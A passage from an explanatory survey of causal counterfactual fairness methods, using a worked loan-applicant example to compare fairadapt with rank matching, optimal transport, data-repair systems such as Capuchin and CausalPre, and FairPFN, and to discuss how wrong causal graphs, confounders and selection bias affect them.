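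The reply abandons feature adjustment. As Weinberger points out, a hirer's perception of a candidate's race can't explain the qualifications she acquired years earlier. If the lender believed that its applicant was a man, she would still have 15 years of education and a salary of 45 thousand. Changing the lender's perception could reveal a loan officer's bias, but it couldn't produce the figures of 16 years and 52 thousand. To get those, an analyst would have to suppose that every teacher and employer had perceived her as male since childhood, which is the kind of lifelong change the reply was meant to avoid.

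Perceptions may also be impossible to isolate. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. If the woman wears a pointed hat, they see a witch casting a spell with a wand. If she doesn't, they see a lady talking to herself and moving a branch. The hat changes both who they think she is and what they think she is doing.

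Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychological research suggesting that race works like this too. People are more likely to interpret a push as violent when they think the person pushing is Black, and more likely to classify someone as white when that person wears high-status clothes. An experiment that varies perceived race while holding perceived behaviour constant may therefore describe a situation that real observers seldom experience. Such experiments can still be useful, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge, but researchers have to decide which of the resulting beliefs count as part of perceiving race and defend that choice.

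### Treating race as a summary of other features

Mossé and colleagues keep race itself as a cause but place it at a higher level of description than the features it summarises. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. Changing the object from red to blue would also change its shade, but its redness still caused the peck. On their account, race summarises many lower-level social and natural features in the same way, so an analyst should expect that changing race will always change some of those features.

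This answers the charge that causal models can't accommodate social construction, but it means giving up the idea that "had she been a man" describes a single alternative. Changing red to blue could likewise mean changing it to cyan or turquoise. The bird pecks at neither, so the choice of shade doesn't affect what it does. A summary works best as a cause when all the changes it covers have nearly the same effect, but different ways of being a man lead to different salaries. The lender would have to specify which features constitute sex and which version of the applicant as a man it means. Mossé and colleagues accept that such choices are partly moral, and think their framework is valuable because it makes them explicit.

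### Changing the features and leaving sex alone

Bothmann and colleagues avoid changing sex or race, citing Kohler-Hausmann's critique as a reason, and intervene only on the variables downstream of the protected attribute. Their rank matching gives the applicant the same 16 years and 52 thousand as fairadapt when it uses the true distributions and men as the reference group. They interpret these figures as her record in their normatively desired world, where sex has no effect on the outcome, rather than as the record she would have had as a man.

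Quantile preservation is then part of the definition of the desired world, not an assumption that could be false. But the lender can no longer appeal to what would have happened. If the applicant asks why she should have 16 years in the desired world and not 12, or 14 like the average man, the lender has to answer that people ought to keep the standing they achieved within their group. The lender also gives up counterfactual fairness as a standard, since it compares the decisions a person would receive as a member of different groups. Bothmann and colleagues stress that the two ideas differ, even though they look alike.

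The reply also doesn't fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. The graph still has arrows from sex to education and salary, and the analyst deletes those arrows to model the desired world. Someone who thinks that these patterns in education and salary are part of what sex is will object to the arrows, whichever variable the analyst then changes.

Bothmann and colleagues also want to use the method to find the individuals who suffer most from discrimination, by comparing predictions in the real world with predictions in the adjusted one. This seems to bring back a claim they had given up. In the lender's example, a woman with 15 years of education whose salary is z standard deviations above the average for comparable women gains 6 + z thousand, so the highest earners would appear to have suffered most. If the definition reversed salary ranks but kept education ranks, she would gain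 6 − 11z thousand, and the lowest earners would appear to have suffered most. The data fit both definitions equally well, so the list of victims depends on how the analyst defines the desired world.

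## What if the causal graph is wrong or incomplete?

Fairadapt's guarantees assume that the user has drawn the right causal graph. The graph must include every arrow, each pointing in the right direction, and the user has to list any hidden confounders, which are unmeasured common causes of two variables. Selection into the sample must also not depend on the variables in the data. Few users can be sure that all these assumptions hold, and comparing predictions across groups will miss many of the mistakes.

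The comparison misses them because fairadapt can equalise groups without any correct causal knowledge. Suppose the lender makes sex a root, puts the other variables in any order, and draws an arrow from each variable to all the later ones. If nothing is resolving and the ranks are accurate, women's adjusted features will have the same joint distribution as men's, whatever really causes what. Only the claim about what a particular woman would have had as a man depends on the causal story. With no resolving variables, the errors have these effects:

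| Error | Demographic parity | Individual adjusted records |
|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | Can fail | Can be wrong |
| Reversed arrow between two features | Holds if no arrow is missing | Can be wrong |
| Unlisted confounder of the protected attribute and a feature | Holds if no arrow is missing | Can be wrong |
| Selected sample | Holds only within the sample | Can be wrong |

### Missing arrows

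If the lender forgets the arrow from sex to education, fairadapt does not adjust education. The applicant's adjusted salary is then 50 thousand instead of 52 thousand, and demographic parity fails, just as if the lender had labelled education a resolving variable. A missing arrow can therefore exempt a variable from adjustment without anyone having argued for the exemption.

If the lender instead leaves out the arrow from education to salary, fairadapt ranks each woman's salary among all women, so the adjusted salaries have the wrong correlation with education.

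An unnecessary arrow does much less harm. If education had no connection with salary, comparing the applicant only with women who have the same education would not change her rank, but it would leave fewer people to estimate the rank from. Fernandes Machado and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated records in which two features depended on the group but not on each other. Adding an arrow between the features, in either direction, hardly changed the counterfactual values.

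A lender who is unsure whether one variable affects another should therefore usually draw the arrow. The package also accepts an ordering of the variables instead of a list of arrows, and then treats each variable as a possible cause of all those after it. Plečko and colleagues note that listing the actual arrows should work better when the relationships are linear.

An arrow can easily go missing, as it does in the paper's simulated admissions example. The text and diagram have gender directly affecting the final score, but the list of arrows in the printed code omits this effect. The paper describes this list and the full ordering as equivalent, but after adjustment women's scores are still 0.066 lower than men's with the list and only 0.006 lower with the ordering.

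The missing arrow may not explain the difference. When gender is a root of the graph, the package can fit men and women separately, which lets it correct a direct effect of gender even without the arrow. Each figure also comes from a single run with 500 training students, so the difference could be due to chance or the forests' settings.

### Arrows that point the wrong way

Reversing one arrow can change a person's result noticeably. In a simulated example by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, a model scores people on two features and their group. One person in group 0 has a score of 18.2%. The score this person would have had in group 1 depends on which feature causes the other:

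| | Feature 1 causes feature 2 | Feature 2 causes feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Changing only the group | −10.7 points | −10.7 points |
| Changing the feature that is the cause | +15.6 points | +14.5 points |
| Changing the feature that is the effect | +38.2 points | +34.2 points |
| Counterfactual score | 61.4% | 56.3% |

(The printed formula for the score gives group 1 a bonus, but the reported numbers fit only a penalty of the same size.) A lender that requires a score of 60% would approve this person under one graph and reject them under the other. Under both graphs, the adjustment turns group 0's feature distribution into group 1's, so comparing the groups cannot show which graph is right.

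The direction of the arrow matters much less for the loan applicant. If the lender adjusts salary first and then education given salary, she gets 15.8 years of education and a salary of 52.1 thousand, instead of 16 years and 52 thousand. The results are close because the correlation between education and salary is similar for women (0.62) and men (0.55). If the features are normally distributed and equally correlated in both groups, the order makes no difference. A lender who is unsure which way an arrow points can run the adjustment both ways and count how many decisions change.

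A reversed arrow can also affect whole groups when some variables are resolving. If education is resolving, fairadapt looks up each woman's new salary among men with the same education. This assumes that education affects salary, and it is wrong if the effect runs the other way, for instance because people work to pay for a degree.

### Hidden common causes

Suppose a lender treats race as the protected attribute and doesn't record where applicants live. Everyone in one region earns 40 thousand and everyone elsewhere earns 30 thousand, regardless of race. If 75% of the baseline group and 25% of the other group live in the richer region, the two groups' average salaries are 37.5 and 32.5 thousand. Fairadapt would attribute the whole 5 thousand difference to race and raise the other group's average by that amount.

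The adjusted salaries would satisfy demographic parity, but they would compensate people for a disadvantage that race did not cause. Changing someone's race would now change their prediction, so even the population-level guarantee about interventions on the protected attribute would fail. Whether region is a confounder depends on why the groups live where they do. If discrimination pushed one group out of the richer region, region is one of the effects of race, and the lender may well want to correct for it.

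Confounding is a more serious worry for race than for sex. Few things influence both a child's sex and their later salary, but children inherit race from the same parents who give them money, a neighbourhood and a school. Plečko and Meinshausen concede that readers might disagree with their assumption that the COMPAS data have no hidden confounders.

The 2024 version of the package lets users declare hidden confounders, drawn as double-headed arrows. Plečko and colleagues use a theorem by Jin Tian and Judea Pearl to decide when the adjustment is still possible. It is possible if no chain of double-headed arrows connects the protected attribute or a resolving variable to any variable that it directly affects. For example, if one hidden factor affects sex and age and another affects age and salary, the chain sex ↔ age ↔ salary breaks this rule when sex directly affects salary. The package may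 return an error when it cannot compute the adjustment from the declared graph.

The condition on resolving variables matters for the lender. Suppose talent, which nobody records, raises both education and salary, and education is resolving. Fifteen years of education is one standard deviation above the average for women but only half a standard deviation above the average for men. A woman with 15 years is therefore probably more talented than men with the same education, so their salaries understate what she would have earned as a man.

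The size of the error depends on why educated people earn more. Each extra year of education is associated with 2 thousand more in salary. If education causes all of that increase, her adjusted salary of 50 thousand is correct. In a linear model, it should be 51 thousand if talent accounts for half of the increase, and 52 thousand if talent accounts for all of it. The lender can't tell from its records which of the three is correct.

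If education is not resolving, this problem disappears. Fairadapt then compares her with men who have 16 years of education. They hold the same education rank among men as she does among women, so we have no reason to think they are less talented than she is.

### More comparisons for confounded features

When two features share a hidden cause, fairadapt may have to compare people on more than a feature's direct causes. Suppose the lender also records savings, which depend directly on salary, and having rich parents raises both salary and savings. Two women earn 45 thousand, one with 12 years of education and the other with 18. The woman with 12 years earns far more than expected for her education, which makes it more likely that her parents are rich and that she has savings. To rank her savings correctly, fairadapt has to compare her with women who have the same education as well as the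 same salary.

For a variable V, the package calculates the "extended parents"

Pa(V) = (C(V) ∪ pa(C(V))) ∩ an(V).

C(V) contains V and every variable that a chain of double-headed arrows connects to it. The formula adds the direct causes of all these variables, then keeps only V's ancestors, an(V), which are the variables that affect V directly or indirectly. For savings, C(V) consists of salary and savings, so the extended parents are salary, education and sex. If the graph has every possible arrow, V's direct causes include all its ancestors, so the extended parents are the same as the direct causes.

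The package doesn't cover every case in which the data could provide an answer. One exception is front-door identification, which works when a hidden factor affects both the protected attribute and the outcome but not the variable between them. Suppose race affects repayment only through salary, and parents' wealth is a hidden common cause of race and repayment that doesn't affect salary. The repayment rate if everyone's race were set to a is then

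P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σₐ′ P(Y | s, a′) P(a′).

The formula takes the salaries of group a and, for each salary, averages the repayment rates of all the groups, weighted by group size. This graph passes the rule above because no chain of double-headed arrows connects race to salary, but Plečko and colleagues say the package does not support it. The lack of support probably matters little in lending, because the graph would require parents' wealth to affect repayment without affecting salary.

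A lender that suspects a confounder but can't measure it can still examine how much it might matter. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis, and the range of 50 to 52 thousand for the applicant is a small example. Kilbertus and co-authors published a general version in 2019. According to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025), their method keeps the graph fixed, varies how strongly the noise terms are related, and bounds the resulting violation of counterfactual fairness. The user still has to decide how strong a hidden relationship is plausible, since that can't be determined from the data.

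### Samples that leave people out

Selection can create an association that exists only in the sample, or hide one that exists in the population. Suppose the lender's records cover only past borrowers, all of whom had to earn more than 40 thousand. In the worked example, men earn 6 thousand more than women on average, but among people above the threshold the gap is only 2.6 thousand. The gap shrinks because, to pass, a woman has to be much further ahead of other women than a man has to be ahead of other men.

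The adjustment would then be too small. If we ignore education, a woman who earns 45 thousand ranks as high among all women as a man who earns 52.1 thousand does among all men. Among past borrowers, the man whose rank matches hers earns only 48.5 thousand. Fairadapt could therefore equalise the salaries in the borrowers' records perfectly and still leave a gap among new applicants.

The UCI Adult census data have a different selection problem. The causal graph researchers commonly use for these data implies that sex is independent of age and race, but in the sample it is not. Drawing arrows from sex to age and race would make the graph fit, but fairadapt would then change people's ages and races, so Plečko and Meinshausen dropped records instead. They could match the ages exactly because the data contain more men than women at every age.

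The researchers lost almost half their data by making the correction, and their results don't cover people who are not white. The correction also removes only the associations they looked for. If the sample also over-represents women with unusually high incomes, matching on age does not correct that.

For their later example with US government employees, Plečko and colleagues instead declared a hidden common cause of sex and the demographic variables. The identification rule allows this because sex does not affect those variables, and it let them keep everyone in the sample. But declaring a confounder does not restore people missing from the sample. The researchers warn that selection bias could invalidate conclusions about discrimination, and leave correcting for it to future work.

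### Can software find the graph?

Drawing a causal graph by hand gets harder as the number of variables grows. Valério and colleagues note that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs. Causal discovery algorithms narrow these down by looking for ones that fit the statistical dependencies in the data.

But many graphs fit the data equally well. If every pair of the lender's four variables is connected, any of the 24 possible orders of sex, education, salary and repayment can produce the same data. We can use common sense to place sex first and repayment last, which leaves two orders, but we can't tell from dependencies alone whether education affects salary or salary affects education.

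Valério and colleagues therefore use many graphs instead of choosing one. They resample the training data, run a discovery algorithm on each resample, and collect all the graphs that fit equally well. For each graph, they fit a causal model, generate a counterfactual record for every person, and check whether a classifier's prediction changes. The method measures how much an audit of a finished classifier depends on the graph, but it does not adjust any data for training.

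On simulated data, the results depended heavily on what the user told the algorithm in advance. They changed the protected attribute from 0 to 1 and counted how many of a logistic regression's negative predictions became positive:

| Restriction on the graph | Average share that changed | 95% interval across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
| The features cannot affect the protected attribute | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
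| The protected attribute cannot directly affect one chosen feature | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |

Without any restriction, in some graphs the features caused the protected attribute, so changing the attribute had no effect on the features. The other two restrictions gave fairly narrow intervals but opposite conclusions. A narrow interval means that the graphs give similar results, which may be because the user has ruled out the true graph.

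For the COMPAS data, the team assumed only that race, age and sex affect the other variables and not the reverse, with no arrows among the three. They tested a logistic regression that did not use race as an input. Across 352 graphs, changing white defendants to Black turned 26.5% of its predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, with an interval of 24.5% to 29.1%. This is good evidence that the finding does not depend on exactly how the remaining arrows are drawn.

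The audit of the Adult data suggested no discrimination, though with high uncertainty, until similar restrictions were added. It then found with high confidence that the classifiers treated women unfairly. Yet the restrictions increased uncertainty about the graph from 0.50 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 means that the graphs agree about every arrow. Valério and colleagues explain that the unrestricted algorithm had assigned high confidence to unrealistic arrows.

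Automated discovery is therefore useful alongside human judgement but replaces it poorly. The algorithm in these experiments assumes that there are no hidden confounders and no selection bias, so the lender can't use it to detect either problem. It is most helpful for showing which uncertain arrows affect the result. A fairadapt user could similarly run the adjustment under every plausible graph and look for people whose decisions change.

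An older proposal, by Russell and co-authors in 2017, builds this uncertainty into training. According to Valério and colleagues, the user writes down several plausible causal models, and the training objective pushes the predictor towards approximate counterfactual fairness under all of them at once. This protects people only against mistakes the user thought of. Each additional model also constrains the predictor further, which is likely to reduce accuracy when the models disagree.

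Another approach in their survey, by Zuo and co-authors, needs only a partly known graph. It predicts from features that the protected attribute definitely does not affect. This avoids most of the difficulty, but it would leave this lender with no features.

### When a relevant feature is missing

Sometimes a variable that would help the prediction is missing from the data. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a university that awards scholarships by predicting academic success, with socioeconomic status as the protected attribute. Because richer students can pay for preparation and repeated attempts, the university decides that test scores may not influence the prediction. But a poor student's high score may also be a sign of resilience, which nobody recorded, so excluding the scores discards that information too.

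Their method, LatentPre, is designed to recover it. The method first removes the arrows to the outcome from the protected attribute and from features the university considers unacceptable. It then adds a hidden variable with a few possible values, which affects both the outcome and some of the unacceptable features. The algorithm alternates between estimating each person's probable value of the hidden variable and re-estimating how that variable relates to the other variables. When the fit stops improving, it draws new training data from the fitted model.

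LatentPre needs several separate sources of information about the hidden variable to give it a definite meaning, so it splits the relevant unacceptable features into two sets and removes the direct connections between them. This distorts the data somewhat, which Zheng and colleagues accept because those features no longer influence the outcome.

The method was tested by deleting one useful feature from the Adult dataset, one from COMPAS and six from a larger census dataset. Discrimination was measured by comparing the odds of a positive prediction between groups, among people with the same acceptable features.

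| Dataset | Reduction in discrimination | Loss of predictive performance |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75% | 0.4% |
| COMPAS | 50% | 0.3% |
| Census-KDD | 83% | 2.6% |

Most of LatentPre's fairness gain comes from removing the unacceptable arrows in the causal graph, while the hidden variable mainly limits the loss of performance. LatentPre was compared with other pre-processing methods, but not with fairadapt.

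LatentPre also assumes that the hidden variable is independent of the protected attribute. That may be reasonable for resilience, if it is equally common among rich and poor students, but not for parents' wealth in a study of race or the unrecorded region in the lending example. Zheng and colleagues checked that their estimated variable was almost unrelated to sex and race, but the method constructs the variable to have this property. The check can't show whether some other unrecorded factor differs between the groups.

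## How do other ways of adjusting features differ?

Fairadapt needs a causal graph, and the lender may not trust the one it has. Some alternatives don't need a graph, while others use one but compute the new values differently. Many of them give the lender's applicant, who has 15 years of education and a salary of 45 thousand, nearly the same adjusted record. They differ more in what the lender has to know beforehand and what it can claim about the result.

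### Matching ranks one column at a time

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) describes the oldest of these methods, which predates fairadapt by five years. The method is meant to stop models from selecting one group at less than 80% of another group's rate. For each numerical feature, it finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the feature with the median of those values (the midpoint if there are two groups).

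In their invented example, women's scores on a university entrance exam average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get an adjusted score of 625. The adjusted values for the lender's applicant would be 15.5 years of education and a salary of 48.6 thousand. The lender doesn't have to choose a baseline group, because men's values fall as women's rise. It can also move everyone only part of the way, accepting some disparity to keep more accuracy.

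The method leaves the outcome labels alone. It can't handle categories without an order, which Feldman and colleagues dropped from their data.

The proof that nobody can guess a person's group from a repaired feature covers only one feature at a time. As an earlier section explained, matching each feature separately leaves the correlation between education and salary at 0.62 for women and 0.55 for men. If the lender approved people whose salary was at least one standard deviation further above average than their education, it would still approve 14% of men and 12% of women.

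The gap could be much larger with other features. If two features always rose together among men, but one always fell as the other rose among women, each feature could have the same distribution for both sexes and a model could still tell men from women by using the two together.

Feldman and colleagues' own test for disparate impact would detect this. It trains a classifier to guess the protected attribute from all the other features. If a decision selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and breaks the 80% rule, people's groups can be guessed from the decision with an average error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8. For a lender that approves 40% of women, this limit is 45%. If the best possible classifier has a higher error rate, the approvals can't break the rule.

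Without a graph, the method can't distinguish effects of sex from spurious associations. If the lender's advertising had attracted young women, the method would raise their recorded ages, whereas fairadapt would leave them unchanged.

The groups used for ranking can differ from the protected groups. Feldman and colleagues point to a Texas rule that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas. The rule ranks students within their schools, and school correlates with race, so nobody has to record a student's race.

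### Ranking residuals

The rank matching of Bothmann and colleagues, which leaves sex itself unchanged, requires the same kind of graph as fairadapt. The difference in computation is that it models averages instead of whole distributions. For salary, the steps are:

1. Fit one model that predicts women's salaries from education, and another for men's.
2. Subtract each prediction from the actual salary. The difference is the residual.
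3. Rank the applicant's residual among those of all women.
4. Find the men's residual at the same rank.
5. Add it to the men's predicted salary at her adjusted education.

The applicant's residual is 5 thousand and the matching men's residual is 6 thousand, so her adjusted salary is 46 + 6 = 52 thousand, the same as under fairadapt.

The two methods agree here because the example satisfies an extra assumption of the residual method:

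S = m_a(E) + ε_a.

Here m_a(E) is the average salary for people of sex a with education E. The error ε_a may vary more among men than among women, but its distribution must not depend on education.

Suppose instead that women's salaries have a standard deviation of 3 thousand at 12 years of education and 7 thousand at 18 years, with equal numbers of women at each level. A woman who earns 5 thousand more than predicted is at the 95th percentile if she has 12 years of education and the 76th if she has 18. The residual method pools all the women and puts her at the 86th percentile whatever her education. A quantile forest compares her with women of similar education, so in principle it can find her correct rank, but Plečko and Meinshausen warn that forests may do worse in this situation.

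In return, the residual method needs less data. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), which uses both methods, describes it as estimating only the locations of distributions instead of the full distributions. The lender can rank the applicant against every woman in its records instead of the few who resemble her.

For yes-or-no features, the method ranks the residuals of predicted probabilities, which avoids fairadapt's random draw. The adjusted values can be badly wrong when many people have the same prediction. In the earlier example, 40% of women and 50% of men have a degree, and nothing but sex affects whether someone has one. All women without a degree have a residual of −0.4 and a rank of 0.6. The men's residual at that rank is 0.5, so the adjusted value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and every woman ends up with a degree. A continuous cause such as age reduces the problem,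 because predictions then differ from person to person.

### Moving the whole record at once

Optimal transport can match all the features together. With a single feature this amounts to rank matching, but with several the software pairs women's records with men's to minimise the average squared distance between paired records. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021), by De Lara and co-authors, generalises this by treating any pairing that turns one group's distribution into the other's as a model of counterfactuals, even if the pairing is random or doesn't minimise the distance. Features still change together, but the user doesn't have to specify which features cause which.

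For normally distributed features, Fernandes Machado and colleagues give an exact formula. With μ for a group's averages and Σ for its covariance matrix, a woman's record x becomes

μ_men + M(x − μ_women),

where M is the symmetric, positive definite matrix for which M Σ_women M = Σ_men. The applicant's record becomes 15.8 years and 52.1 thousand. Women's adjusted records now have the men's correlation between education and salary as well as the men's averages, so joint matching repairs what column-by-column matching leaves behind.

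However, the result depends on the units, because the distance adds squared years of education to squared thousands of salary. If the lender recorded education in months, the applicant would get 16.0 years and 52.0 thousand. Giving education more weight in the distance brings the result closer to adjusting education first and then salary, while giving salary more weight brings it closer to the reverse order. So a lender that avoids drawing a graph still makes a similar choice when it picks a scale.

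Joint matching also requires the lender to recalculate the matching when someone new applies, unless the features are normally distributed.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues avoid both problems with sequential transport, which moves one variable at a time along a causal graph. The adjusted salary is

s̃ = F_men⁻¹(F_women(s | e) | ẽ).

Here F is the cumulative distribution function of salary at a given education, and ẽ is the applicant's adjusted education. Fairadapt does the same calculation for a continuous variable, so she again gets 16 years of education and a salary of 52 thousand. When every variable has arrows from all the earlier ones, the procedure is the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, a map mathematicians have known since the 1950s.

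Fairadapt and sequential transport differ in how they estimate the distribution. Fairadapt normally uses a quantile forest, while sequential transport weights each past record by how closely the values of the feature's direct causes match the applicant's, then estimates the distribution from the weighted records. On law school data, using a model that included race, fairadapt, sequential transport and joint matching each raised Black students' average predicted chance of an above-median first-year grade by 37 or 38 percentage points. Fernandes Machado and colleagues used the adjusted records to audit finished models and left training on them to future work.

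### Predicting from noise terms or mixed records

Kusner and colleagues, as noted earlier, predict from quantities that the protected attribute did not affect, not from adjusted features. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, describe three levels of this approach:

- Use only recorded features that the attribute does not affect, which are rare in practice.
- Infer an unrecorded cause, such as a law student's knowledge, and predict from that.
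- Assume that each variable is an average given its direct causes plus independent noise, and predict from the noise.

At the third level, the applicant's inputs would be residuals of +2 years of education and +5 thousand in salary. The lender has to assume that these residuals have the same distribution for both sexes, which is false in the worked example. If the lender approved everyone who earned more than 6 thousand above the average for their sex and education, it would approve 16% of men and 12% of women. Using ranks instead of residuals would remove this gap.

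A neural network can also learn such quantities from the data. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) proves that the resulting predictions are counterfactually fair if the network learns perfectly, which no real network does.

Another approach uses a person's actual and counterfactual records together. According to *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, the method in *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) computes a representation of each record and combines the two, for instance by averaging them, before making a prediction. If the representation were just the features, the applicant's would be the average of (15, 45) and (16, 52), which is 15.5 years and 48.5 thousand. As with the joined records described earlier, her average would be the same if she were a man.

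The average is almost identical to the record from Feldman and colleagues' method, but it is justified differently. The average makes her prediction counterfactually fair only if the second record is what hers would have been, so the lender still needs a causal model. Mixing seems to preserve useful information. On synthetic data with known counterfactuals, Robertson and colleagues found that averaging the predictions for both records gave lower errors than predicting from unaffected features and noise terms.

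All these methods carry a person's own noise over into the counterfactual. Generali Lince and colleagues instead keep a student's underlying ability but draw fresh noise. Their condition therefore concerns the distribution of predictions for people with the same ability, not what would have happened to one particular student. This condition is weaker, but it doesn't depend on whether the student would have kept the same rank.

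### Repairing the data set

Database researchers treat unfairness as a data-cleaning problem. They alter the training data until certain statistical independences hold, rather than estimating what a woman's record would have been had she been a man. The user sorts the columns into three groups: sensitive columns, such as sex; admissible columns, which are allowed to influence the outcome even if sex affects them; and inadmissible columns, which are not allowed to influence it. Admissible columns serve the same role as fairadapt's resolving variables. In the repaired data, the outcome should be independent of the sensitive and inadmissible columns among people with the same admissible values.

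Salimi and Rodriguez (2019) prove in *Capuchin* that this sorting can be enough for a fairness guarantee without a complete causal model. Their system inserts and deletes whole records, changing as few as possible. Suppose education is admissible and salary is not, and that among people with 15 years of education, 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women repaid. Deleting the records of 25 women who defaulted leaves 60 of 75 women who repaid, which matches the men's rate of 80%. Within this education group, the system would also have to equalise repayment rates across salary levels.

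The guarantee, called justifiable fairness, is that sex can influence predictions only through admissible features. For every set of features K that includes all the admissible ones, and all values k,

P(Ŷ | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ | do(A = 1), do(K = k)).

The lender can score new applicants on their original records and leave sex out of the model, so it doesn't have to ask their sex. But earning 5 thousand more than comparable women doesn't improve the applicant's score, because salary no longer helps to predict repayment.

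An exact repair may therefore achieve little more than deleting the sensitive and inadmissible columns. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* reports that Capuchin reduced discrimination on the Adult census data about as much as deletion did, with much higher accuracy. The 2019 overview attributes this advantage to Capuchin enforcing the independence only approximately, so some of the extra accuracy may come from the dependence that the repair was supposed to remove.

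*OTClean* (2024) uses optimal transport to find the smallest change to the data's distribution that makes the independence hold. Solving this exactly is slow, so the method adds a term that favors spreading the changes over many records, which makes the problem much easier to solve.

*CausalPre*, by the team behind LatentPre, criticises both systems for damaging other relationships in the data. In its hiring example, a repair of this kind could produce data in which all women are weak and all men are strong. CausalPre keeps the joint distribution of the features and changes only how the label depends on them:

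P_fair(features, Y) = P(features) × P(Y | features that are neither sensitive nor inadmissible).

Estimating the first factor directly is impossible for large tables, since 20 features with 10 values each allow 10²⁰ combinations. CausalPre instead groups closely related columns into small, overlapping sets, estimates the distribution within each set, and draws new records one set at a time. The training data then consist of synthetic records, so there is no adjusted version of an actual applicant to compare with the original.

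The team tested the method with three types of classifier on Adult, COMPAS and Census-KDD, which has 196,130 records and 28 columns. They trained the classifiers on repaired data and tested them on unmodified data. They measured discrimination with the same comparison of odds as in the LatentPre tests.

- On Census-KDD, CausalPre reduced discrimination by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for random forests and 59% for neural networks. Predictive performance fell by less than 0.7%, and the repair took under two minutes.
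- On Adult, predictive performance was on average 1.67% higher than with the faster version of Capuchin, with similar or better fairness.
- On COMPAS, it was fairer than OTClean, but a version of OTClean that also repairs the test data predicted better.

CausalPre was the only method that always produced less discrimination than the original data and better predictions than deleting columns. OTClean ran out of memory on the two larger datasets. CausalPre did well on speed and accuracy, but considerable discrimination remained on Census-KDD, and the team did not compare CausalPre with fairadapt.

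The guarantee also depends on how the user sorts the columns. CausalPre lets columns in a further category, those unrelated to the sensitive attribute, influence the label freely. If the lender put occupation in this category even though sex affects it, sex would influence the predictions through occupation. The user doesn't have to draw a graph, but still has to answer some of the same questions, such as whether sex affects occupation.

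### Training on synthetic causal worlds

FairPFN requires even less from the user. It adapts the approach of TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. As *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) explains, TabPFN's developers train it once on millions of synthetic tasks generated from structural causal models, and it receives real data only when someone uses it to make predictions.

Robertson and colleagues trained FairPFN on about 1.5 million randomly generated causal models. Each model produced a table in which a protected attribute affected the features and the outcome. The researchers then deleted the arrows leaving the protected attribute and ran the model again to obtain fair outcomes. FairPFN learned to predict these fair outcomes from the biased table. Training took about three days on one graphics processor.

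A lender would give FairPFN its past records, mark the sex column and receive predictions for new applicants. In effect, FairPFN averages over the causal models φ that could have produced the data D:

p(y_fair | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y_fair | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ.

Here x is the applicant's record, p(D | φ) is how well causal model φ explains the lender's data, and p(φ) is how common such models were in training. When several causal models fit the data equally well, the answer depends on p(φ), which the researchers set when they designed the synthetic worlds. The causal assumptions are now in the training data instead of the lender's graph, so the lender can't easily inspect or correct them.

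Each of those worlds has one protected attribute, which has two values and no causes. When the researchers added a second protected attribute or gave the attribute a cause, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. This failure is dangerous because the lender would still receive plausible predictions and might believe they were fair. FairPFN also removes every effect of the attribute, so the lender can't exempt education.

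The method worked well under the right conditions. On 600 synthetic datasets, the attribute's remaining average effect was mostly within 0.2 of zero, and the largest errors came mainly from datasets with fewer than 250 records. On the law school and Adult data, the remaining effect was below 0.01. But calculating the effect on real data required an assumed causal graph, so a lender without one couldn't run this check. On the law school data, removing the influence of race also made the predictions correlate more strongly with sex.

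### The methods side by side

| Method | What changes | What the user must supply | Guarantee if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairadapt | Features and labels that the attribute affects | Causal graph | Same prediction whatever the person's group |
| Feldman and colleagues' rank matching | Each ordered feature separately | Each person's group | Each feature has the same distribution in every group |
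| Residual-based warping | Features and labels that the attribute affects | Causal graph | The attribute has no effect in the adjusted world, and people keep their ranks |
| Joint optimal transport | All features together | Each person's group and a measure of distance | The features have the same joint distribution in both groups |
| Sequential transport | Features, in causal order | Causal graph | Same counterfactual records as fairadapt for continuous features |
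| Noise terms | Inferred noise replaces the features | Causal model | Same prediction whatever the person's group |
| Mixed records | A combination of actual and counterfactual records replaces the features | Causal model | Same prediction whatever the person's group |
| Capuchin, OTClean and CausalPre | The training data as a whole | A sorted list of columns | The attribute influences predictions only through admissible features |
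| FairPFN | The predictions | The protected column | No formal guarantee; the effect should disappear if the data resemble the synthetic worlds |

A lender that only wants equal approval rates has little reason to draw a causal graph. It would do better to transport the features jointly than to match each column separately. If the lender wants to tell the applicant what she would have earned as a man, it needs both a causal graph and an assumption about her rank, whichever software it uses.

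## What do the experiments show?

In experiments on census, court and lending data, fairadapt reduces the parity gap about as well as competing methods, usually with little loss of measured accuracy. The evidence that it finds the right values for individuals is much weaker. Rank matching can equalise groups even if its causal assumptions are false, so a small parity gap can't confirm that the lender's applicant would have earned 52 thousand as a man.

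### The original comparison

Plečko and Meinshausen used fairadapt to predict high incomes in the Adult census data, after the cut to white people with matched ages, and reoffending in the COMPAS data. They split each dataset at random 20 times, using 75% for training and 25% for testing, and labelled no variables resolving. They compared fairadapt with four alternatives:

- an ordinary random forest
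- a random forest trained without the protected attribute
- reweighing, which gives some training records more influence than others
- the reductions method, which searches for a classifier that violates demographic parity by no more than a chosen limit.

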